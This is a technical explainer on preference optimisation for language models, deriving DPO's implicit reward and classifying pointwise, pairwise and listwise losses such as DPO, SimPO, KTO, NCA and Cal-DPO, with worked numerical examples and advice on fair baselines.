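# Baselines for preference optimisation of language models: pointwise, pairwise and listwise objectives and how to compare them fairly

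## Preference training and the purpose of a baseline

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements, made by people or other AI models, about which responses to a prompt are better. The developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then trains it on preferences. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts preference training as one of three methods in current "post-training", alongside fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. To show that a new preference method is worth using, researchers compare it with baselines, which are older methods or the model before preference training.

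### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities:

π(y|x) = p(t₁|x) · p(t₂|x, t₁) · p(t₃|x, t₁, t₂) · …

The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Because a product of hundreds of small numbers is awkward to work with, researchers use its logarithm, which is a sum. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log-probability is about −4.6. Longer responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities. At 0.5 per token, a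 good answer of 300 tokens has a log-probability of about −208. Some methods therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, although Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the result no longer strictly represents a probability.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of responses that somebody has selected as good. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

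L_SFT = −log π(y|x)

averaged over the dataset. This is the loss of the original text-prediction training, except that the prompt's tokens do not count towards it, so the model practises answering and not the writing of questions. The effect can be quick. In an exercise that Lambert sets, a small untuned model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, and after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and stops.

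SFT has no way to use a bad response. It treats every example in the dataset as something to imitate, and its loss has no term that makes a response less likely. Good examples are also harder to collect than judgements of quality, because telling a good answer from a bad one takes less skill than writing a good one.

### Forms of preference data

The simplest record is a single response with a rating. Chat services collect these with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and annotators can also score responses from 1 to 5.

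Preference pairs are more common in research. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Researchers write the chosen response as y_w (winner) and the rejected one as y_l (loser). Some annotation schemes also record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, the researchers reduced each rating to a binary choice before training.

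A ranked or scored list holds several responses to one prompt, with an order or a number for each. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue in *LiPO* that collecting lists is practical because reading the prompt takes time, and an annotator who has read it once can rank several answers. In their main experiments, they replaced annotators with a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human choices. They sampled eight responses per prompt, had the reward model compare every pair, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning.

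Researchers routinely convert one form of preference data into another, which can lose or add information. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) converts each annotator's choice of one response out of four into three pairs, with the chosen response as the winner of each. This is faithful to the data, since nobody ranked the other three. Reducing a scored list to its order loses the sizes of the gaps between scores. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists with scores (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), which become identical once only the order counts, though the second is close to a three-way tie. Splitting a pair into one "good" and one "bad" response adds a claim that the judge never made, because the judge only said that one was better and they may both have been wrong or both fine. Any comparison between methods that need different forms of data involves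 a conversion like these.

### From choices to a reward

Preference data consist of choices, while training needs a number to push up. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge choosing y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

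where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters: add 100 to both rewards and the prediction stays the same. The model is an approximation (real judges contradict themselves and each other in ways that no single number per response can capture), but most of the field builds on it.

Given a reward, the obvious aim would be a policy whose responses earn as much of it as possible. In practice the reward is itself an estimate, reliable only for text like the text that people judged, and a policy that chases it without restraint drifts into responses where the estimate is wrong. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model:

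maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The factor β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref for the same gain in reward.

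### The implicit reward

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on it. Take one prompt and write out the KL term. The quantity to maximise is the average, over responses from π, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of

log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

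That would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but it does not sum to 1 over all possible responses. Call its sum Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) repairs the denominator and gives the distribution

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), which depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy but not on π. The KL divergence is smallest, namely zero, when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the best policy: the reference policy with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

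r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every response the model could possibly give, which nobody can afford to compute. But it has no y in it. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and it drops out:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π_opt(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_opt(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

and the difference is all that the Bradley–Terry model requires.

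For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 2 and 1, and β is 1. Then Z(x) is about 5.05, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The two log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. They differ by 1, as the rewards do, and adding log Z(x) = 1.62 to each gives the original rewards. If the rewards were 102 and 101, the best policy and both log-ratios would be the same, and only Z(x) would change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy.

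The term β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is called the "implicit reward". It is the reward for which the current policy π would be optimal, even though π is still being trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual baseline in this field, fits this reward to people's choices, which trains the policy directly without a separate reward model. However, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so a method that looks at one response at a time needs another way to set what level of implicit reward counts as good for a given prompt.

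### What a baseline is for

A baseline isolates the effect of one change. If two training runs differ only in their loss, any difference between the resulting models is due to the loss or to chance. If the runs also differ in data or learning rate, the result compares the two setups as a whole and cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the other changes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes ablation, which applies the same logic within a single method by removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring the effect.

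Preference methods often need baselines that isolate each change, because many of them change several things at once. SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference policy, divides log-probabilities by length and adds a minimum margin by which the chosen response should lead. If SimPO beat DPO, that result would not show which of these changes helped. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) added only the margin to DPO, and performance fell steadily as they raised it.

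The right baseline depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer, and papers on preference training address at least three such questions.

One purpose of a baseline is to show whether a method works at all. The essential baseline for this is the model before preference training, and no rival preference method is needed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before any further training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 31% of the problems and the one with 7 billion solved 76%. A final score of 80% would therefore be a gain of 49 percentage points for the smaller model but only 4 for the larger one. SFT on the chosen responses is also a necessary baseline, because a preference method may improve a model merely by exposing it to good answers, in which case the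 rejected responses contributed nothing.

Whether one loss beats another is a narrower question, and answering it requires the older loss as a baseline, trained from the same starting model on the same data and tuned with equal care. Beating SFT is not evidence that a new loss is better than an older one. Li built a software framework for such tests, in which methods that learn from a fixed dataset share everything, even the order of the data, except the loss function. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) instead keeps DPO and its training procedure fixed and changes only the dataset, so its results can be used to compare datasets but not losses.

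A developer also needs to know whether a method is the best use of a budget. Comparing methods on equal data doesn't answer this, because a developer with a fixed sum can buy different data for different methods. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on models under 10 billion parameters, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples divided in various proportions between SFT and preference data. Below about 1,000 examples, using only SFT data worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture worked best, often one with more preference data than SFT data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

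Those budgets count examples, which treats SFT examples and preference labels as if they cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce their mathematics data, an SFT example cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011, so $23 would buy 10,000 SFT examples or about 21,000 preference labels. Prices for human annotation are different, and the best division may change with them. The baseline for a claim about budgets is anything else the same money could have paid for, including more SFT data and methods with no preference loss, such as reinforcement learning.

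### Why the matter is in dispute

Dozens of variants of DPO now exist, and nearly every paper introducing one reports that it beats DPO. Zhao and colleagues observe that these results are hard to compare because the papers use different base models, datasets, training setups and measures of success. New variants are still appearing. *LSC-DPO* (October 2026) proposes one and compares it with ten named baselines, nine of them alternatives to plain DPO.

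Tuning is probably the hardest of these differences to see from outside. DPO came out in May 2023, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people took until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made it work. Those settings included unusually low learning rates. A researcher who tunes a new loss for weeks and runs DPO once, with settings from someone else's project, can therefore produce a real gap in scores that has little to do with the losses. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) had already objected to papers that combine several changes without showing which of them produced the gain.

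Researchers with no variant of their own to promote have sometimes found smaller gains. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tried four well-known variants on two tasks of writing Amazon reviews, found no consistent gain over DPO, and used DPO from then on. That was a preliminary check, scored partly by word overlap with real reviews, so it is weak evidence on its own. But larger controlled studies also report that many of the published advantages shrink or vanish under equal conditions, and Lambert concludes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. The studies disagree about which differences remain. Li found no variant significantly better than DPO, Zhao and colleagues report gains from combining a few components, and Gorbatovski and colleagues trace most of the remaining difference to whether a loss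 compares two responses or scores each one separately.

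## How objectives are classified: the score and the loss

Most preference objectives have two parts, a score and a loss. Each response's score is a number computed from the probability that the policy assigns to that response. The loss combines the scores of the responses to a prompt with the judge's labels. Liu and colleagues write the loss as l(ψ, s), where ψ stands for the labels and s for the scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat the score and the loss as two separate ways in which methods can differ.

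Method names don't make the division between score and loss clear. DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) apply the same preference loss to different scores. ORPO shares its score with aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) but uses a different loss. DPO and ASFT differ in both score and loss.

Training adjusts the model in small steps against the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, this gradient is a sum with one term for each response:

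∇L = Σᵢ (∂L/∂sᵢ) · ∇sᵢ

The factor ∂L/∂sᵢ comes from the loss. It is a single number that determines whether an update raises or lowers the response's score, and how strongly. The factor ∇sᵢ comes from the score and determines how the update changes token probabilities.

### Three common scores

The **log-ratio** to the reference policy is the implicit reward from DPO:

s = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

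It measures how much more or less likely the response has become since preference training began.

The **length-normalised log-probability** is the average per token, where |y| is the number of tokens:

s = (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

SimPO uses this score. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) takes the exponential of the same average, without β. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

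The **log-odds** compare the probability of producing a response with the probability of not producing it:

s = log(p/(1 − p))

ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds as the score, with the geometric mean of the token probabilities as p. Averaging over tokens is essential because the probability of a whole response may be e^(−40), which makes 1 − p so close to 1 that the log-odds are practically identical to the log-probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the log-odds, unlike the log-ratio, do not come from maximising reward with a KL penalty.

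Consider one prompt with three responses, A, B and C, and set β to 0.1 for the log-ratio.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy log-probability | −40 | −30 | −50 |
| Reference log-probability | −48 | −32 | −45 |
| Length in tokens | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Log-ratio score | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Average log-probability | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
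| Log-odds | −0.54 | −1.25 | −0.91 |

The log-ratio puts the responses in the order A, B, C, and the average log-probability puts them in the order A, C, B. The plain log-probability gives a third order, B, A, C, mostly because B is short. Suppose that a judge prefers B to C. The log-ratio already ranks B above C, with a margin of 0.7, but the average log-probability ranks B below C, with a margin of −0.25. The two scores differ because C was even more likely before training, with an average log-probability of −1.125 per token. The log-ratio measures the change from training, which made C less likely, but C is still more likely per token than B.

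The log-odds always rank responses in the same order as the average log-probability, since both rise with p. But Gorbatovski and colleagues show that the gradient of the log-odds is that of log p divided by 1 − p, which makes it larger by a factor of 1.58 for A and 1.29 for B. The factor is greater for responses that are already likely. If the loss has an equally large gradient with respect to each response's score, the log-ratio gives every token in A and B a gradient of the same strength. The average log-probability makes it twice as strong for tokens in B, because B has half as many.

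One variant of DPO uses a different score, −β π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), which comes from reversing the direction of the KL divergence in the usual penalty. In the example it keeps the order A, B, C, but the scores become about −0.00003, −0.014 and −14.8, so nearly all the difference is between C and the other two. Gorbatovski and colleagues put this score, and another from a method called AlphaPO, first into a pairwise loss and then into a pointwise one without changing the formula for either score, which cleanly separates the score from the loss.

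Their main comparison of scores is less controlled because they kept each method's original treatment of length. The log-odds methods average over tokens and the log-ratio methods do not, so comparing the two groups varies the length normalisation as well as the score.

### The constant-shift test

A simple test separates pointwise losses from the rest: add the same constant to every score for one prompt and see whether the loss changes. These are typical losses of each type, where s_w and s_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses:

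- pointwise: −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l)
- pairwise: −log σ(s_w − s_l)
- listwise (softmax): −log[exp(s_w)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)], with the sum over all responses to the prompt

This comparison uses the log-ratio scores from the example, with A as the chosen response and C as the rejected one. For the listwise loss, A is the best of the three. Adding 1 to every score gives 1.8, 1.2 and 0.5.

| Loss | Before the shift | After adding 1 |
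|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Pairwise | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Listwise (softmax) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The pairwise loss stays the same because it depends only on the margin, which is 1.3 before and after the shift. The softmax loss also stays the same, because the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, e, which cancels. The pointwise loss changes because nothing in it cancels the constant. A's term improves, but C's term gets worse by more.

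Gorbatovski and colleagues prove the same point with gradients. For each prompt, they add up the factors ∂L/∂sᵢ over the responses. In any pairwise loss the total is zero, because the upward push on the chosen response's score cancels the downward push on the rejected one's. In the pointwise loss above, the total for a pair is σ(s_w) + σ(s_l) − 1, which is zero only if the two scores are equally far above and below zero. For A and C it is about 0.07, so the loss would fall if both scores moved down a little. Shifting both by −0.15, to 0.65 and −0.65, would reduce it the most. A pointwise loss thus sets a level for the scores as well as a gap between them. Experiments are needed to show whether this extra requirement harms the trained model.

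A real policy cannot raise or lower every score at once, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1. But the responses in a dataset are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and their log-ratios can rise or fall together if the total probability of the other responses changes to compensate.

The term β log Z(x), which cancels out of DPO, is a constant of this kind. SimPO needs no reference policy for a similar reason. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. The log-ratio per token is then the average log-probability plus log V, and log V cancels in the pairwise loss.

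The test gives a yes or a no, but the strength of the effect depends on β. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a β of 0.003 worked best for APO-Zero, a pointwise method, on Llama 3.1 8B. With this β, the scores of A and C in the example shrink to 0.024 and −0.015. The pushes on the two responses in the pointwise loss above are then about 0.5 each and almost cancel, with a total of 0.002. A pointwise loss with a small β therefore behaves almost like a pairwise one until the log-ratios are large.

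Pairwise and softmax losses both pass the test, but we can tell them apart by removing a response and checking whether the treatment of the others changes. The pairwise loss for A against B is 0.44 with or without C. In the softmax, A's share of the total is 0.55 with C in the list and 0.65 without it. When only A and B are left, the two losses are identical.

A formula written as a sum over pairs can still be listwise. Liu and colleagues' method, LiPO-λ, applies the pairwise logistic loss to every pair in a list, but weights each pair according to the two responses' current positions in the whole ranking. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change those positions, so LiPO-λ also passes the shift test.

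### Origins in web search

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise come from learning-to-rank, the branch of machine learning that trains search engines to order documents. A model scores each candidate document for a query, and the search engine sorts the documents by score. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) gives the usual division. A pointwise loss is a sum over the documents for a query, a pairwise loss is a sum over pairs of those documents, and a listwise loss is defined on the whole list.

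To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Several preference methods are then older ranking losses with a new score. DPO uses the pairwise logistic loss from RankNet (2005), with log-ratios as scores. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a preference method from about the same time as DPO, uses the hinge loss from RankSVM (2002), which falls to zero once the better item's score leads by a set amount. The softmax loss goes back to ListNet (2007).

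Ranking researchers also knew about the constant shift. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) calls a loss "translation-invariant" if adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and shows that most effective ranking losses have this property. The shift doesn't affect sorting, because the order of the documents stays the same, but it causes problems when the scores themselves are needed. *RD-Suite* (2023), a benchmark for training small ranking models to imitate large ones, warns that the large model's scores can fall in any range, including below zero, where many losses for the small model are not properly defined.

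The analogy with search is limited because a search engine only sorts existing documents, whereas a language model has to write. Lowering every document's score by the same amount leaves the search results unchanged. But if the log-probabilities of all the responses in a preference dataset fall by the same amount, the policy has moved probability to text that no judge has seen, and a pairwise loss stays the same. Xiao and colleagues report that DPO and SimPO tend to make both chosen and rejected responses less probable. Pairwise and listwise losses have generally beaten pointwise ones in search, but for this reason that is only weak evidence that they will do so in language models.

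### Rival classifications

Other authors use the same three words for a different division. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, survey both preference losses and reinforcement learning. They start from the observation that nearly every training method changes the policy by

(coefficient) × ∇log π(token)

averaged over the tokens of a response. The methods differ in the coefficient, and the survey classifies them by how many responses it takes to calculate it.

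In DPO, the coefficient has magnitude β(1 − σ(s_w − s_l)), so it depends on two responses. With A chosen and C rejected, it is about +0.021 for A and −0.021 for C. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the reward of one response at a time, and the survey classifies it as pointwise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The survey classifies it as listwise.

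Counting responses works even for methods that have no preference loss, but the count is not always clear. ReMax, a simpler alternative to PPO, subtracts the reward of a second response from that of the first. Gao and colleagues concede that this makes it pairwise, but they discuss it with the pointwise methods for ease of explanation. They also count rejection-sampling fine-tuning as pointwise. This method samples responses, keeps the good ones and applies the SFT loss to them, so the coefficient is 1 for a response it keeps and 0 for one it discards. It is pointwise if it keeps responses by a fixed rule, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. But RAFT, one of the survey's examples, ranks the samples with a reward model and keeps the best, so each response's coefficient depends on the others.

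*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into three groups by the source of the training signal: reinforcement learning with a reward model, methods that learn directly from preferences, and methods that sample several responses and imitate the best. This groups GRPO with PPO, and DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. The division is practical for engineers because a reward model has to be trained and stored. However, its boundaries depend on how the methods are run. Spangher and colleagues run DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, so they need a source for those preferences. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the choice between online and offline data as separate from the algorithm.

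*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) proposes three axes for classifying objectives: the model of how people choose, the means of keeping the policy near its reference, and whether the data are online or offline. On the first axis, PPO, DPO, SimPO and GRPO fall under Bradley–Terry, and KTO does not. The survey also presents KTO as a special case of a general objective, ΨPO, which it defines as a function of the difference between two log-ratios. KTO cannot be a special case under this definition. Adding the same constant to both log-ratios leaves any such function unchanged, but the survey's formula for KTO has separate terms for good and bad responses and does not contain the difference between them.

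Different authors therefore classify GRPO as a listwise method, a reward-model method or a Bradley–Terry method. A claim such as "listwise methods perform better" is hard to interpret without knowing which classification is in use. The shift test is useful for comparing losses on fixed data because anyone can check it from the formula. It does not cover GRPO or PPO, because it needs scores from the policy and these methods use rewards instead. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding a constant to every reward in the group changes nothing, but this is a property of the training signal and not of the policy's probabilities.

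### Methods that fit badly

KTO evaluates one response at a time, subtracting a reference point from its log-ratio. It estimates this reference point from other examples in the same training batch. Adding a constant to the scores for one prompt barely moves the reference point, so the loss changes and KTO counts as pointwise. Adding the constant to every log-ratio in the batch, including those used in the estimate, would leave the loss unchanged unless the estimate hit its lower limit of zero. KTO is therefore sensitive to the level of one prompt's scores relative to those of other prompts, and much less to the overall level.

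Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) adds two pointwise terms to a pairwise one. The pairwise term is DPO's logistic loss without β, and the pointwise terms are squared errors that pull the chosen response's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected response's towards −1/(2β). Gorbatovski and colleagues class Cal-DPO as pointwise, and it does fail the shift test. But they define a pointwise loss as a sum of separate terms for the chosen and the rejected response, and Cal-DPO does not meet that definition because its logistic term depends on both.

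The choice of β makes the label even more doubtful. The best value they found for Cal-DPO on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0003, which puts the targets at about ±1,667. A's log-ratio is 8 and C's is −5, so both are far from their targets. The squared terms push A up with a strength of 3,318 and C down with a strength of 3,324, so the net push on their common level is only 6. In this range Cal-DPO is nearly pairwise in practice, so its results are weak evidence about pointwise losses in general.

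RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) starts from a ranked list, so Gao and colleagues classify it as listwise. But it splits the ranking A, B, C into the pairs A against B, A against C, and B against C, and penalises each pair that the policy has in the wrong order. With the average log-probability as the score, only B against C is in the wrong order, and removing A would not change its penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore describe RRHF as a pairwise objective on listwise data, and it is also pairwise by the removal test.

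The data can also be paired when the loss is not. ASFT, APO-Zero, noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and SimPER normally train on preference pairs, but their losses treat the two responses separately, so unpaired good and bad responses would be enough.

The table below classifies the main methods by the shift and removal tests. The last column counts the adjustable numbers in the loss, excluding the learning rate, which every method needs. The counts for DPO, IPO, SLiC, SimPO, KTO and SimPER are from Xiao and colleagues, and the rest come from the methods' formulas. IPO (identity preference optimisation) is a variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. λ is usually the weight of an added term, such as the SFT loss.

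| Method | Score | Loss type | Data needed | Reference policy | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio | Pairwise | Pairs | Yes | 1 (β) |
| IPO | Log-ratio | Pairwise | Pairs | Yes | 1 (β) |
| SLiC | Log-probability | Pairwise, plus SFT | Pairs | No | 2 (margin, λ) |
| SimPO | Average log-probability | Pairwise | Pairs | No | 2 (β, target margin) |
| ORPO | Log-odds | Pairwise, plus SFT | Pairs | No | 1 (λ) |
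| RRHF | Average log-probability | Pairwise, plus SFT | Ranked lists | No | 0 |
| Cal-DPO | Log-ratio | Pairwise and pointwise terms | Pairs | Yes | 1 (β) |
| KTO | Log-ratio minus a batch reference point | Pointwise | Good and bad responses | Yes | 3 (β and a weight for each label) |
| NCA | Log-ratio | Pointwise | Good and bad responses | Yes | 1 (β) |
| APO-Zero | Log-ratio | Pointwise | Good and bad responses | Yes | 1 (β) |
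| ASFT | Log-odds | Pointwise, plus SFT | Good and bad responses | No | 1 (λ) |
| SimPER | Average log-probability | Pointwise | Good and bad responses | No | 0 |
| DPO, list version | Log-ratio | Listwise | Ranked lists | Yes | 1 (β) |
| LiPO-λ | Log-ratio | Listwise | Scored lists | Yes | 1 (β), plus a choice of weighting functions |

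## Pointwise objectives: learning from one response at a time

A pointwise objective needs only a response and a label, so it can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the term β log Z(x) does not cancel for a single response, so the method has to set a level for the scores in some other way. Simpler methods use the same target for every prompt, and more complex ones estimate a level from the data.

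The methods also differ in where the gradient of the loss vanishes. A response stops contributing to training once it reaches such a point. This determines how far a method raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, and whether it still learns from examples that the policy gets badly wrong.

In the formulas below, ρ is the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and s is the score. Except in ASFT, s = βρ.

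### Losses with a fixed target

The simplest pointwise loss is regression. Point-MSE (mean squared error) gives each response a target t and penalises the squared distance from it:

L = (s − t)²

The squared-error loss, (s − t)², compares the score s of each response with a target t, such as a rating, or 1 for good and −1 for bad. Its gradient with respect to s, 2(s − t), is zero only when the score equals the target, so training lowers even a good response's score if it exceeds the target. Liu and colleagues used this loss and the sigmoid loss below as baselines for their listwise method.

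The policy may be unable to reach the targets. The earlier prompt has two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5 each, rewards of 2 and 1, and β = 1. Regression on the rewards sets target log-ratios of 2 and 1, which would require probabilities of 3.7 and 1.4. The best policy has log-ratios of 0.38 and −0.62, because log Z(x) must be subtracted from both rewards.

Sigmoid cross-entropy, or point-sigmoid, is the pointwise loss from the shift test. It treats the score as the output of a classifier:

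- good response: L = −log σ(s)
- bad response: L = −log σ(−s)

The pointwise logistic loss needs only a good or bad label for each response. For a response with score s, the gradient with respect to s has magnitude 1 − σ(s) if the label is good, which shrinks as the score rises, and σ(s) if the label is bad, which shrinks as the score falls. The magnitude is therefore close to its maximum of 1 when the score strongly disagrees with the label, whether the error is in the policy or in the label.

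In the shift test, with A labelled good and C bad, adding 1 to both scores raised the total loss from 0.845 to 1.127. A's loss fell from 0.371 to 0.153, but C's rose from 0.474 to 0.974.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proved that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same pair. The sigmoid loss for the pair is

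log[(1 + e^(−s_w))(1 + e^(s_l))] = log[1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l)) + e^(−s_w) + e^(s_l)]

and the DPO loss is the same expression without the last two terms. Those terms are positive, so driving the sigmoid loss to zero also drives the DPO loss to zero. This explains how separate labels can teach a preference, but the link is loose when the loss is far from zero.

*ASFT* (2024) uses the sigmoid loss with the log-odds as the score, and adds the SFT loss on the chosen response. Since σ turns log-odds back into a probability, Gorbatovski and colleagues show that the whole loss simplifies to

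L = −(1 + λ) log p_w − λ log(1 − p_l)

where p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. ASFT is therefore SFT with extra weight, plus a term that makes bad responses less likely. The push on log p_w is always 1 + λ, so learning from a good response stops only when its tokens are almost certain. The push on log p_l is λp_l/(1 − p_l), which vanishes as the bad response becomes unlikely. With λ = 1, ASFT pushes A's average log-probability up with a strength of 2 and C's down with a strength of 0.40, so most of the training signal is imitation.

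Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) comes from a guessing game. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine drawing a response from either the best policy or the reference policy, with equal chances, and asking a classifier which one it came from. The correct probability for the best policy is π_opt/(π_opt + π_ref), which equals σ(log(π_opt/π_ref)). For a preference pair, the resulting loss is

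L = −log σ(s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_l)

The middle term pushes the chosen response's score down, since the reference policy could have produced that response too. The upward and downward pushes on this score cancel at s_w = log 2, or about 0.69. The downward push on the rejected response's score approaches zero only as that score falls without limit. A's score of 0.8 is above log 2, so NCA pushes it down slightly.

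Chen and colleagues also give a version for K rated responses to one prompt. Each response gets a weight w from a softmax over the ratings, and the pushes balance at s = log(Kw). The target is therefore positive for responses with above-average weight and negative for those with below-average weight.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, drop the logarithm from the sigmoid loss. Their APO-zero is

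L = −σ(s_w) + σ(s_l)

For either response, the gradient with respect to its score s has magnitude σ(s)(1 − σ(s)). This is largest, at 0.25, when the score is zero, and approaches zero as the score moves far from zero in either direction. APO-zero therefore makes little correction to a response whose score is far on the wrong side of zero, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also leaves hard examples unlearned.

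The table shows the pushes on A and C in the example. A plus sign means that training raises the score.

| Loss | A | C | A after adding 1 | C after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-MSE, targets 1 and −1 | +0.40 | −1.00 | −1.60 | −3.00 |
| Sigmoid | +0.31 | −0.38 | +0.14 | −0.62 |
| NCA | −0.03 | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| APO-zero | +0.21 | −0.24 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| DPO, for comparison | +0.21 | −0.21 | +0.21 | −0.21 |

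### Estimating the level

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, define their mix of pairwise and pointwise terms as

L = −log σ(ρ_w − ρ_l) + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))²

The targets come from giving the chosen response a reward of ½ and the rejected one −½. If real rewards are available, the targets become r/β. Cal-DPO needs pairs because of its logistic term. With β = 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5, and the gradient vanishes very close to them. C's log-ratio is already −5, but A's is 8, so the loss pulls A down with a strength of 6. Like point-MSE, Cal-DPO leaves out log Z(x), and it gives every chosen response the same target regardless of the prompt.

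Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), the method that Jung and colleagues built on their proof, estimates the level from the scores themselves:

- good response: L = −log σ(s − δ)
- bad response: L = −w(x) log σ(−(s − δ))

The shift δ is a running average of the midpoint between the mean scores of good and bad responses. For a single pair, this midpoint brings the sigmoid loss as close as possible to the DPO loss. For A and C, δ would be 0.15 and the loss 0.840. Adding 1 to both scores would raise δ to 1.15 and leave the loss unchanged. But BCO uses one δ for all prompts, so it corrects only a shift that they share. BCO's pushes fade as those of the sigmoid loss do, but relative to δ instead of zero.

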